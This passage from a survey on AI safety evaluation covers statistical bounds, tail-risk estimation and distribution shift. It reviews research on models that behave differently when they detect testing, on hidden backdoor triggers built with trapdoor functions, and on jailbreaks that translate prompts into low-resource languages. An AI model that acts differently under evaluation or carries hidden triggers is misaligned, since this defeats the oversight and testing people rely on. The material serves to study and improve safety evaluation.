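A single sample with mixed weather would have hidden most of this. Qwen2-VL's mistake in the rain was to be too cautious, since a right turn was always possible in these scenes, though Chaudhary and colleagues present its sharp drop in performance as a critical safety risk. LLaVA's answers about stopping seem more worrying. It was wrong at least 70% of the time in clear weather, and in one case it described the road as clear when there was a barrier straight ahead. Both are small, general-purpose models, and the intervals apply only to images the simulator can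 produce.

### Certain bounds for a prompt, sampled bounds for many

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Anyone with access to these probabilities can calculate the exact probability of a whole response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The verifier BEAVER (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this to bound how often a model violates a property on a given prompt, with no sampling error.

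BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses. At each step it takes the most probable unfinished response and runs the model once to get every possible next token. An oracle judges the finished responses. Suppose the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 0.55, the violations 0.15, and the unfinished responses the remaining 0.30. The probability of an acceptable response must then be between 0.55 and 0.85, however the unfinished ones turn out.

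Wadhwa and colleagues called a prompt risky if this probability is below 0.9, so the prompt in the example is certainly risky even though 30% remains unresolved. They tested five open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, for three violations, which were leaking a real email address, writing insecure code and continuing a text in a toxic way. Each task had 300 prompts, and checking a prompt took about two minutes in the code and toxicity tasks.

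The BEAVER paper compares its verifier with a baseline that samples responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky as the baseline did on toxicity, but only 1.2 times as many on code. The larger figure is partly due to the choice of baseline, which also had to produce bounds that are certain. A tester who accepts 95% confidence could do much better than the baseline by counting violations among the sampled responses. If six of ten are toxic, the Clopper-Pearson method gives a lower bound on the violation rate well above 10%, using about as much compute as BEAVER.

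Each BEAVER bound applies to a single prompt. To bound the share of risky prompts across a distribution, Wadhwa and colleagues paired ordinary requests with adversarial system prompts (instructions that precede the conversation), drew 300 pairs before any verification, and applied the Clopper-Pearson method to the number that BEAVER certified as risky. For each model, at least 42% of privacy prompts and at least 27% of code prompts were risky, with 95% confidence. On toxicity, the minimum was lowest for Qwen3-4B, at 14%, and highest for three other models, at 83% to 90%. BEAVER left many prompts undecided, but the minimums still hold because those prompts count as not risky.

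The same bounds can test whether a model's answer follows from its written reasoning. In two reasoning models, 22% and 49% of the reasoning chains that contained secure draft code led to an answer that BEAVER certified as risky, a risk that a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed.

A certificate has to state which text-generation settings it covers, because they can change the result a great deal. Chaudhary and colleagues combined Lumos with BEAVER and found that Qwen3-4B's average probability of keeping an email address private was between 0.52 and 0.76. When they instead sampled one response per prompt with the model's default settings, the interval was 0.94 to 0.99. BEAVER's bounds cover every response the model could give at its raw probabilities, whereas default settings often exclude unlikely tokens.

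BEAVER is much better at showing that a model is risky than at supporting a claim like the assistant claim. Responses in these tests had at most 32 tokens, and on toxicity Gemma-3-12B still had about 29% of its probability unresolved on average. Certifying a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 would require resolving at least 99.99% of the probability, for responses that may be hundreds of tokens long.

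### Very rare outputs

A model that refuses a request once may comply if asked again. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's default answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the model's answers were randomly sampled 10,000 times per request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

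An automated judge made these decisions, and its mistakes add up over so many samples. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 answer in 10,000 would by itself produce at least one flag for 63% of requests. Judge error probably doesn't explain the whole result, since Olmo-3-7B reached only 18% under the same procedure.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the change. If a harmful answer is 100 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as one hundredth of a harmful answer. With 500 samples they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change its rate by several orders of magnitude, so a rate measured on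 one wording does not reliably predict the rate for another.

These estimates have no guaranteed margin of error. If the altered model rarely gives a kind of harmful answer that the original gives, a small sample may miss it and the estimate will probably be too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a guaranteed lower bound on the rate of harmful answers. Its method searches the same kind of tree as BEAVER but favours branches where the model's internal activity resembles that of harmful answers. The total probability of the harmful branches it finds can't exceed the true rate, even if the search favours the wrong branches.

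The experiments used Phi-4 and two Llama models, with a budget of about 1,000 tokens per experiment. For a question to Phi-4 about the ingredients of an explosive, the lower bound was as small as 3.6 × 10⁻³⁴ at one setting. Ordinary sampling found nothing and gave an interval from 0 to 0.26, though a budget that small allows only about a dozen full-length answers.

A lower bound can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe, because the true rate of harmful answers may be far higher than the bound. A bound of 10⁻³⁴ is of little use, because an event with that probability will never happen in practice. Llama-3.2-3B's bound of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ on a similar prompt is more useful, since it implies at least 400 harmful answers if people send the prompt a billion times. The oracle only checked whether an answer named one of three chemicals, which is a crude test of harm.

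### Forecasting the worst prompt

A test with 1,000 prompts will probably not include one as risky as the worst of the millions that users send. Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict that worst case in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each test prompt, they measured the probability *p* that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. These measurements distinguish a prompt with *p* = 0.001 from one with *p* = 0.000001, although both would usually look safe after a single response.

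The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), and assume that among the riskiest prompts

log(share of prompts that score above *ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Under this assumption, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log *p* for the riskiest one by the same factor. Here is an invented example in which the factor is 0.75:

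| Prompts | −log₁₀ *p* for the riskiest | *p* for the riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.0056 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 0.02 |

A developer could measure the first two rows and calculate the rest.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with versions of Claude 3 and 3.5. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

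Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts. A factor of ten is useful for deciding where to investigate further, but too coarse to support a claim with a fixed limit.

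The forecast depends on the riskiest test prompts resembling the riskiest prompts in use. Suppose that, in the invented example, 1 prompt in 20,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model comply 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has only a 5% chance of including one. If it includes none, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would still be 2%, while the actual figure would be 90%. The ordinary prompts don't reveal the problem, even though the developer sampled from the right distribution. The zero-failure bound remains valid because it limits only the average rate, to which these prompts add 4.5 failures per 100,000.

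The mathematical analysis in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the forecast error into random noise, error from fitting a straight line to a curve, and error from rare kinds of input missing from the test. The missing inputs always make the forecast too low.

They also forecast how likely eleven models of up to 32 billion parameters were to begin a reply to a real, toxic user prompt with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for every model. At the number of prompts where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. This comparison is harsh because it uses each model's worst case and each forecast was based on only 44 prompts. Curvature may also account for some of the error.

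Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast accurate. In one experiment, a small model had to guard a password. Only 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none. Training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, while correcting the forecast without changing the model reduced it less than sixfold. Their early attempts on real toxic prompts produced models that answered mostly in asterisks. A gentler version of the training kept the replies normal and reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. The training data in the password experiment included the optimised attacks, so the result doesn't show that the method would help with a kind of attack the developer has never seen.

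## What theory says when use differs from testing

Suppose a driverless vehicle fails on 0.01% of clear trips and 2% of snowy trips. In testing, 1% of trips are snowy, so the failure rate is

0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 2% ≈ 0.03%

In use, 60% of trips are snowy, and the rate is

0.4 × 0.01% + 0.6 × 2% ≈ 1.2%

The second rate is forty times higher, although the vehicle is the same and the testers counted correctly. Theorists have identified some conditions under which testers can convert their results to a new mix, and some under which conversion is impossible.

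### Reweighting the test results

Testers who recorded the weather can correct their figure without driving any further. They give each trip in context *c* the weight

*w*(*c*) = (share of *c* in use) / (share of *c* in testing)

A snowy trip gets a weight of 0.60/0.01 = 60, and a clear one gets 0.40/0.99, or about 0.4. To estimate the failure rate in use, the testers add up the weights of the failed trips and divide by the total number of trips tested.

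This works only if they know how common each context will be in use and the failure rate within each context stays the same. If the snow in testing was light flurries and the customer drives through blizzards, the 2% doesn't apply.

Reweighting also makes the estimate much noisier. In 10,000 test trips, only about 100 are snowy, and these determine almost the whole result. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

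(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

which comes to about 277 here. There is a 13% chance that none of the 100 snowy trips fails, in which case the testers would estimate a rate of about 0.004%, when the true rate is 1.2%.

If the tests included no snow, the weight would be 0.60 divided by zero, and there would be no snowy test trips to apply it to. The testers could only assume the worst, that the vehicle fails on every snowy trip. They can make this allowance only if they know the missing context exists, and it is small if that context is rare. The assistant claim has a limit of 1 in 10,000, so contexts missing from the tests would have to make up less than 1 in 10,000 responses.

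### Prediction intervals with weights

When a learned component outputs a number, such as the distance to a stopped bus, conformal prediction can put a margin of error around it. Engineers run the component on calibration images with known distances and choose a margin that about 90% of the errors don't exceed. The interval contains the true distance for at least 90% of new images on average, provided the new images are exchangeable with the calibration images.

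Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended this guarantee to a new mix of inputs. Let *w*(*x*) be how many times as common the input *x* is in use as in calibration. For a new input *x*, the error on calibration input *x*ᵢ receives the weight

*p*ᵢ = *w*(*x*ᵢ) / (*w*(*x*₁) + … + *w*(*x*ₙ) + *w*(*x*))

The new input gets the remaining weight. Its error is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The margin is the smallest value such that the errors at or below it have a total weight of at least 90%.

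Suppose engineers have 100 calibration images, one of them snowy, and use the weights from the vehicle example. For a new snowy image, the infinite error has a weight of 60/160, or 37.5%. This exceeds the 10% allowed outside the margin, so the margin is infinite. A braking system can't use an infinite margin, but the engineers can learn from it that they need more snowy images.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90%. Ordinary intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time when the mix of inputs stayed the same and 82.2% when the researchers changed it. Weighting raised the 82.2% to 90.8%. The researchers had created the shift themselves, so they knew *w* exactly.

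The guarantee assumes that *w* is known, that the true answer has the same distribution for a given input in both settings, and that every kind of input that occurs in use could also occur in calibration. It is easy to measure how often it snows, but for a camera, *w* compares the probabilities of whole images, which are harder to estimate. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that this high-dimensional ratio must be known exactly or approximated well. Engineers can estimate it from a large set of unlabelled images from use, if they have one.

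*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the method also assumes the mix in use doesn't depend on the calibration data. An operator would break this assumption by picking the cities with the smallest calibration errors and sending its cars there. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes a separate version of the method for label shift, as in the clinic with fewer sick patients.

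### A bound on error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bounded a classifier's error in a new setting without assuming that the correct labels stay the same. For every classifier *h* in a class *H*,

error in use ≤ error in testing + ½*d* + *λ*

- *d* is a measure of how much the inputs differ. It is twice the largest change, between testing and use, in how often any two classifiers in *H* disagree.
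- *λ* is the error in testing plus the error in use of *h\**, the classifier in *H* for which this sum is smallest.

The proof starts from the fact that, in use, *h* can be wrong only where *h\** is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree in use at most ½*d* more often than in testing, and in testing they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the bound.

Developers can estimate *d* from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to tell test inputs from inputs in use. The easier the two are to tell apart, the larger *d* is. In the snow example, if two classifiers in *H* disagree exactly when it is snowing, *d* is at least 2 × (0.60 − 0.01) = 1.18. The bound on the error in use is then at least 59%, although the true error rate is 1.2%. The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every classifier in *H*, including ones that always fail in snow.

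Estimating *d* from samples adds another term, which grows with the complexity of *H*:

4√((2*D* log(2*m*) + log(2/*δ*))/*m*)

Here *D* is the VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity, *m* is the number of unlabelled inputs from each setting, and 1 − *δ* is the confidence level. If *D* and *m* are both one million, this term is about 21, although an error rate can't exceed 1. For large networks, the bound is therefore more useful for understanding what can go wrong than for certifying a system.

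The bound relies on the assumption that *λ* is small. Ben-David and colleagues use the example of a spam filter trained on some people's email and then given to a new user. If everyone receives the same kinds of email, *d* is zero. But if the new user disagrees with the others on whether an email is spam 30% of the time, no filter can suit both, and *λ* is at least 30%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the same point about methods that try to make the two sets of inputs look alike. Measuring *λ* requires labelled data from use, which developers in this situation usually lack. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) replaces *λ* with a term for how often one setting's correct labelling rule would be wrong in the other, but developers would still need to know something about the new labels.

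### The worst case over nearby mixes

A developer may not know which contexts will become more common but may be willing to assume a limit on how much the mix can change. Distributionally robust methods then bound the loss over every mix within that limit. One such bound is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) describes as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of size *α*. *DORO* (2021) gives it as

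CVaR = min over *η* of { *E*[max(*ℓ* − *η*, 0)]/*α* + *η* }

where *ℓ* is the loss on a random test. If *ℓ* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the failure rate *p* is below *α*, this simplifies to *p*/*α*.

The bound holds for any mix of inputs in which no kind is more than 1/*α* times as common as in testing. In the snow example that factor is 60, so the failure rate in use is at most 60 × 0.03%, or 1.8%, which is close to the true 1.2%. The testers can calculate this bound without knowing that snow is the problem, but they have to be right about the factor of 60. If a context were missing from the tests, the factor would be infinite.

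This protection requires many more tests. To guarantee at most 1 failure in 10,000 responses under any sixtyfold change, an assistant would have to fail at most once in 600,000 responses during testing. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million test responses with no failures.

The choice of distance matters a great deal. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) uses the Hellinger distance, whose square is

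1 − Σ√(*P*(*c*)*Q*(*c*))

for a test mix *P* and a new mix *Q*. Its bound needs only the mean and variance of the loss, so it works for models that nobody can inspect. For the two weather mixes, the squared distance is about 0.29. Other mixes at the same distance could make the vehicle fail on about 52% of trips, so a valid bound for that distance can't be lower.

Worst-case bounds can also be too cautious because the worst subpopulation may consist of whichever trips happened to fail. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) instead defines subpopulations by chosen attributes. The method estimates the model's performance for each combination of attributes and finds the worst group of a given size. In the snow example, the worst 1% of individual trips has a failure rate of 3%, while the worst 1% chosen by weather alone has a rate of 2%. The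 2% figure does not account for causes of failure that the developer left out of the chosen attributes.

### A hidden trigger

The methods described so far can't help when the cause of a failure never appears in the tests. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculated how large the resulting error can be. For example, one model may be safe while another behaves identically except that it always fails on inputs containing a trigger. If the trigger appears in a share *ε* of test inputs and *δ* of inputs in use, the models' failure rates in use are 0 and *δ*.

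With probability (1 − *ε*)ᵐ, none of *m* random tests contains the trigger, and the results are then the same for both models. Whatever failure rate the tester reports, its distances from 0 and from *δ* add up to at least *δ*. The average error over the two models is therefore at least *δ*/2 in these cases, so for at least one model the expected error is at least

(*δ*/2)(1 − *ε*)ᵐ

Srivastava's proof is slightly less economical and gives (*δL*/4)(1 − *ε*)ᵐ, where *L* is the difference in average loss between inputs with and without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. Here are some values for a trigger in 1 of 100,000 test inputs and half of all inputs in use, with *L* = 1:

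| Tests | Chance that the trigger appears | Srivastava's minimum error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 11 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 4.6 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 0.6 |

This *passive* result applies to a tester who only draws random inputs from the test distribution. It rules out the claim that 10,000 clean tests show a model to be safe in any setting. Bounds for the test distribution itself still hold, and there this trigger causes at most 1 failure in 100,000. The result also assumes that the tester has no inputs from use; with ten, the tester would have a 99.9% chance of seeing the trigger.

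Srivastava's practical example is snow, which is an unusually easy trigger to handle because testers can guess that it matters and include more of it in their tests.

An *adaptive* tester chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs. To make such choices useless, Srivastava scatters the trigger across all possible inputs with a random mathematical function, so that every new input has the same chance *ε* of containing it. The minimum error is then

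(*εL*/4)(1 − *mε*)

This is a much weaker result. With the same *ε*, *L* = 1 and 10,000 tests, it comes to about 2 in a million. Scattering the trigger evenly also makes it rare in use, where it again appears in a share *ε* of inputs on average. An assistant with this flaw could easily meet the limit of 1 in 10,000. The result shows that clever questioning can't find every rare flaw, but not that a clever tester would miss a common one.

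Srivastava's construction needs information hidden from the tester to produce a large gap between testing and use when the tester is adaptive. The cryptographic result uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, and the model misbehaves if applying the function to the second part gives the first. Someone with the key can build such a pair for every input in use, so *δ* is 1. A tester without the key would practically never find one.

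The tester must also be unable to compute the function forwards, since otherwise they could pick any second part and calculate the matching first part. The result also relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. If an untrusted supplier could have planted such a mechanism, the result rules out certifying the model through queries alone. But it requires somebody to control both the model and its inputs, so it has little bearing on accidental failures. A single real input from use would also expose the flaw.

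The *internal-access* result is more hopeful. It assumes a probe, a program that reads the model's internal activity and flags inputs that contain the trigger. Let *γ* be the share of triggered inputs it flags minus the share of normal inputs it flags. Srivastava states that

18 ln(12/*η*)/(*γ*²*r*²)

samples from use, and as many from testing, are enough to estimate the failure rate in use to within *r*, with probability 1 − *η*. For *γ* = 0.8 and an error of one percentage point at 95% confidence, that is about 1.5 million of each.

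The printed proof doesn't establish this figure, because its correction for the probe's mistakes leaves out some normalising factors. Suppose the trigger is in 10% of inputs, the model fails on exactly those, and a probe is right 90% of the time both on inputs with the trigger and on inputs without it. The correction would put the failure rate on triggered inputs at about 56%, when the true rate is 100%. A tester who could grade inputs from use would need only about 18,000 of them to measure the failure rate directly to the same precision. The general idea is still reasonable, since a probe could reveal a trigger before the model produces a harmful output. But it requires knowing the probe's accuracy, which is hard without examples of the trigger.

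Testers who can retrain a model have another option. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a proof of concept in which a small amount of further training revealed a hidden behaviour without its trigger. The method needs examples of the suspected behaviour and doesn't recover the trigger. The researchers haven't established how often it misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that isn't there.

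### Different models with the same test results

The test itself could also be a trigger. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses the term *normative indistinguishability* for when an aligned model and a misaligned one give the same results in every test. The paper's theorem assumes that testers see only a finite set of situations, that models can respond to cues associated with testing, and that two models exist that match in all the tested situations but differ elsewhere. It concludes that no test restricted to those situations can tell the two models apart.

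The third assumption is almost the same as the conclusion, so the more interesting question is whether such models exist. Santos-Grueiro gives two examples. In one, a simulated grid with lava, guardrails surrounded the bridge in every test layout but in only half of the layouts in use. One agent always tried to avoid the lava, while the other took a risky shortcut when it detected too few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

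The other example is a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, trained to output one label when its instructions mentioned evaluation and another when they mentioned deployment. It made no errors on new prompts with the original instructions. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, its accuracy fell to 15.9%, and it gave the deployment label for 1 of 1,440 deployment prompts. The experiment shows that ordinary training can create such a switch, but this one depended on exact wording. The switch is therefore a poor stand-in for a system that recognises tests in general, though researchers have observed some recognition of tests in real models.

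Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can differ:

*V* ≤ √(2*I*)

*V* is the largest difference between testing and use in the probability of any set of actions. *I* is the information that the model's observations contain about which setting it is in. If testing and use look exactly alike to the model, *I* is zero and its behaviour must be the same in both. This is a good reason to make tests realistic. However, to guarantee that an assistant's failure rate differs by at most 1 in 10,000, *I* would have to be below 5 × 10⁻⁹ (in natural units, where a fair coin flip carries 0.69). It would be very hard to show that a test is that realistic.

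The theorem shows that testers cannot infer from a system's good behaviour in tests that it is aligned everywhere. They can still find failures, bound failure rates under the tested conditions, and look for differences inside the model.

### Complexity and proof

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) makes a broader claim, which covers proofs as well as tests. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so it is low for a million zeros and almost certainly high for the results of a million coin flips. Hasan encodes an input, the system's output and the policy as a single string *x*. The theorem is that no fixed, sound proof system can prove "*x* complies with the policy and has complexity above *n*" once *n* is large enough.

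To see why, imagine a program that lists all valid proofs until it finds a proof of such a statement, then outputs that statement's *x*. Suppose the program takes 10,000 bits, plus about 20 to write down *n* = 1,000,000. If a proof existed, this program of about 10,020 bits would output a string that, according to the proof, needs more than a million bits. That is a contradiction, so no such proof exists.

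Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because the difficulty is in proving that *x* is complex, and a safety reviewer has no reason to prove that. For example, if the policy is a speed limit of 50 km/h, a simple program can check a log of a million speed readings one by one, however complex the log is. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output instead, but a fixed program would have to check those proofs, so the conclusion, if correct, would apply to them too.

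In practice, the theorem therefore rules out only a verifier that certifies both compliance and high complexity. It is still possible to check individual outputs against a clear rule and to prove properties of particular systems.

### Programs that no rulebook can clear

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each may run. A rulebook here is a finite set of rules under which every approval or rejection comes with evidence that a computer can check. For the requirement "never perform the forbidden action", a rulebook can cover every unsafe program, because the evidence is the step at which the action occurs, but no rulebook can cover every safe program.

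The proof relies on Turing's result that no procedure can determine, for every computation, whether it ever stops. For any computation, one can write a program that runs it and then performs the forbidden action. This program is safe if and only if the computation never stops. A rulebook that approved all safe programs and no unsafe ones would therefore identify every computation that never stops. Since the others can be identified by running them until they stop, the two methods together would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

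Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, is true. Requirements to keep a secret or to eventually answer every request are even harder to check, and a rulebook can't cover all their violations either. For example, a program that hasn't answered a request yet may still answer it later.

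If programs have a time limit, the gatekeeper can run each one in isolation until the limit and see what it does. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than that on every program. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict the checker gives on that program well before the limit will be wrong.

These results rule out a gatekeeper that approves every safe program and rejects every unsafe one with checkable evidence, if programs can perform any computation and run for any length of time. A gatekeeper can still approve only programs of a recognisable safe form and reject some harmless ones, as the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier does. The results also don't affect Claude's proofs about open-source libraries, which concern particular programs and inputs of limited size, or the verified agent framework described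 earlier, which blocks forbidden actions as they occur without needing to predict them. Nor do they cover a neural network that always finishes after a fixed number of operations, though verifying it may still take impractically long.

Pérez-Acle also measured how often the difficulty arises by chance, using 2.2 million random programs with 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs among the longest, but running it for 128 steps missed none at any length. Code written by an AI assistant isn't random, however, and a program designed to get past the gatekeeper could delay its unsafe behaviour until step 129.

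## Experiments that change the context on purpose

Testers can find out which features of a system's context affect its behaviour even when they can't sample from every setting where it will operate. They send the system the same request several times, changing one feature of the context each time, and count the violations. If nothing else differs, a consistent change in behaviour must come from that feature.

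### Paired requests and crossed features

Suppose an assistant breaks a rule on 100 of 1,000 requests in chat and on 120 of 1,000 when it has tools. If the figures come from two benchmarks with different requests, the difference of 2 percentage points has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The tool benchmark might also have harder requests.

Now suppose the testers used the same 1,000 requests both times. The assistant broke the rule on 95 of them in both settings, on 5 only in chat and on 25 only with tools. The standard error falls to about 0.5 points, and the effect of the tools is clear.

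Averages can also hide a change completely. If an assistant gets the same 1,000 requests in English and Amharic, and fails on 100 in English and a different 100 in Amharic, the failure rate is 10% in both languages, although the language changed the outcome for 200 requests.

A model may also commit few violations only because it lacks the skill to commit more. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) tested seven models for three kinds of risk. It used paired conditions and, to account for differences in skill, included a capability reference for each risk.

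Testers study several features together by crossing them, which means trying every combination of their values. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) crossed three features of a patient's question: a single message or a conversation, an evidence-based or an alternative treatment, and a positive or a negative framing. Crossing matters here because a positive framing encourages bad advice about alternative treatments but good advice about evidence-based ones, so averaging over both could make framing seem to have no effect.

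Statisticians say two features interact when the effect of one depends on the other. *SameFact* (2026) crossed two framings of a situation with two sets of options and measured the sensitivity of each model's first action. For a Mistral model, switching the set of options raised this sensitivity by 9.7 percentage points under one framing and lowered it by 18.3 under the other. The average effect was a drop of 4.3 points, which is far from the effect under either framing.

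### New hospitals, new cameras and new random seeds

Researchers ran large experiments of this kind on ordinary classifiers before chatbots were common. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets with realistic changes of context, and standard models did worse after the change on all ten. Here are four of the results:

| Task | Change | Accuracy in the comparison setting | Accuracy after the change |
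|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Detect toxic comments | From the average to the worst demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Classify land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Complete computer code | New code repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% |

A model may score lower on new data because the data is harder, rather than because the context changed. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the individual heads harder to count even for a model trained there. Where they could, Koh and colleagues therefore kept the test images fixed and changed the training data, comparing a model trained on some data from the new setting with one trained on none. The satellite figures come from such a comparison. The tumour figures compare different slides, so harder slides could explain part of that drop.

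WILDS also can't measure how often a change of context matters, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops in performance. They left out several realistic changes that made little difference, including one in which a system recognised objects seen from cars in different locations.

Two models with the same test score can react differently to the same change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary images did not clearly predict which copies would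 be most accurate on pixelated ones.

D'Amour and colleagues call this *underspecification*. Many solutions do equally well on the training data and the ordinary test, and training picks one of them arbitrarily. They also found it in a medical system, where ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test images. So an experiment on one trained copy may not apply to the next, even if the developer retrains the model with the same data and code.

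### Predicting the effect of a change

Testing every model in every context takes a lot of work, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that across many models and several kinds of shift, accuracy on familiar data strongly predicted accuracy on shifted data. This is compatible with underspecification, because they compared a wide range of models, while the 50 copies had almost the same accuracy on familiar data, so it could predict little of how they differed on shifted data.

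The pattern was weaker for the tumour slides, and *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) showed that enough wrong labels in the training data can reverse it, so that models with better ordinary scores do worse after the shift.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposed estimating accuracy in a new setting without labels, from how often pairs of models agree. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this method and nine others on 1,444 models and 29 datasets. It counted a method as effective if its ranking of the models had a correlation above 0.7 with the true ranking. Nine of the ten were effective on a standard set of artificially corrupted photographs, but none were effective on wildlife photographs from new camera locations. The agreement method had a correlation of 0.99 on the corrupted photographs and −0.64 on tumour slides, where it tended to rank worse models higher.

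Success in one new context is also a poor guide to success in another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained language models to judge how one sentence relates to another, then tested them on seven unfamiliar datasets. One model averaged 86.0% on one dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. After controlling for accuracy on familiar data, results on two datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another. The study covers only older models and a single task, but it gives a reason to test each important change directly.

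### Language

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers translated unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data. The prompts' success rate against one widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%.

Recent effects are often smaller. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored 14 models from 0 to 1 for safety on 670 English prompts and on 2,680 prompts in four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both sets. The other twelve scored 0.03 lower on average on the larger set, though three of them scored slightly higher. The biggest drop was 0.12, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The larger set has four times as many prompts as the English set, so a quarter of it is probably in English. If so, the gap between English and the other languages is a third larger than these drops, or 0.16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

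Changing the language of a prompt can make a model's answers more or less safe. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), translating harmful prompts raised the share that an Olmo model answered unsafely from 0% to 13.7%, while a Llama model was most vulnerable in English. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models usually complied with fewer unsafe requests in other languages than in English. A model that knows a language poorly may be unable to give a harmful answer in it, which is one reason to measure capability as well as safety.

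Paired prompts can show which parts of a prompt affect a model's behaviour. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) translated parts of the same prompt separately. Translating the part labelled the "operation" lowered Gemini's refusal rate by 8.3 points in Chinese and 6.7 in Spanish, and DeepSeek's by 6.3 in Spanish. Translating the request lowered refusals by at most 2.3 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Only one of eight interactions between the parts was detectable.

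### Length of conversation

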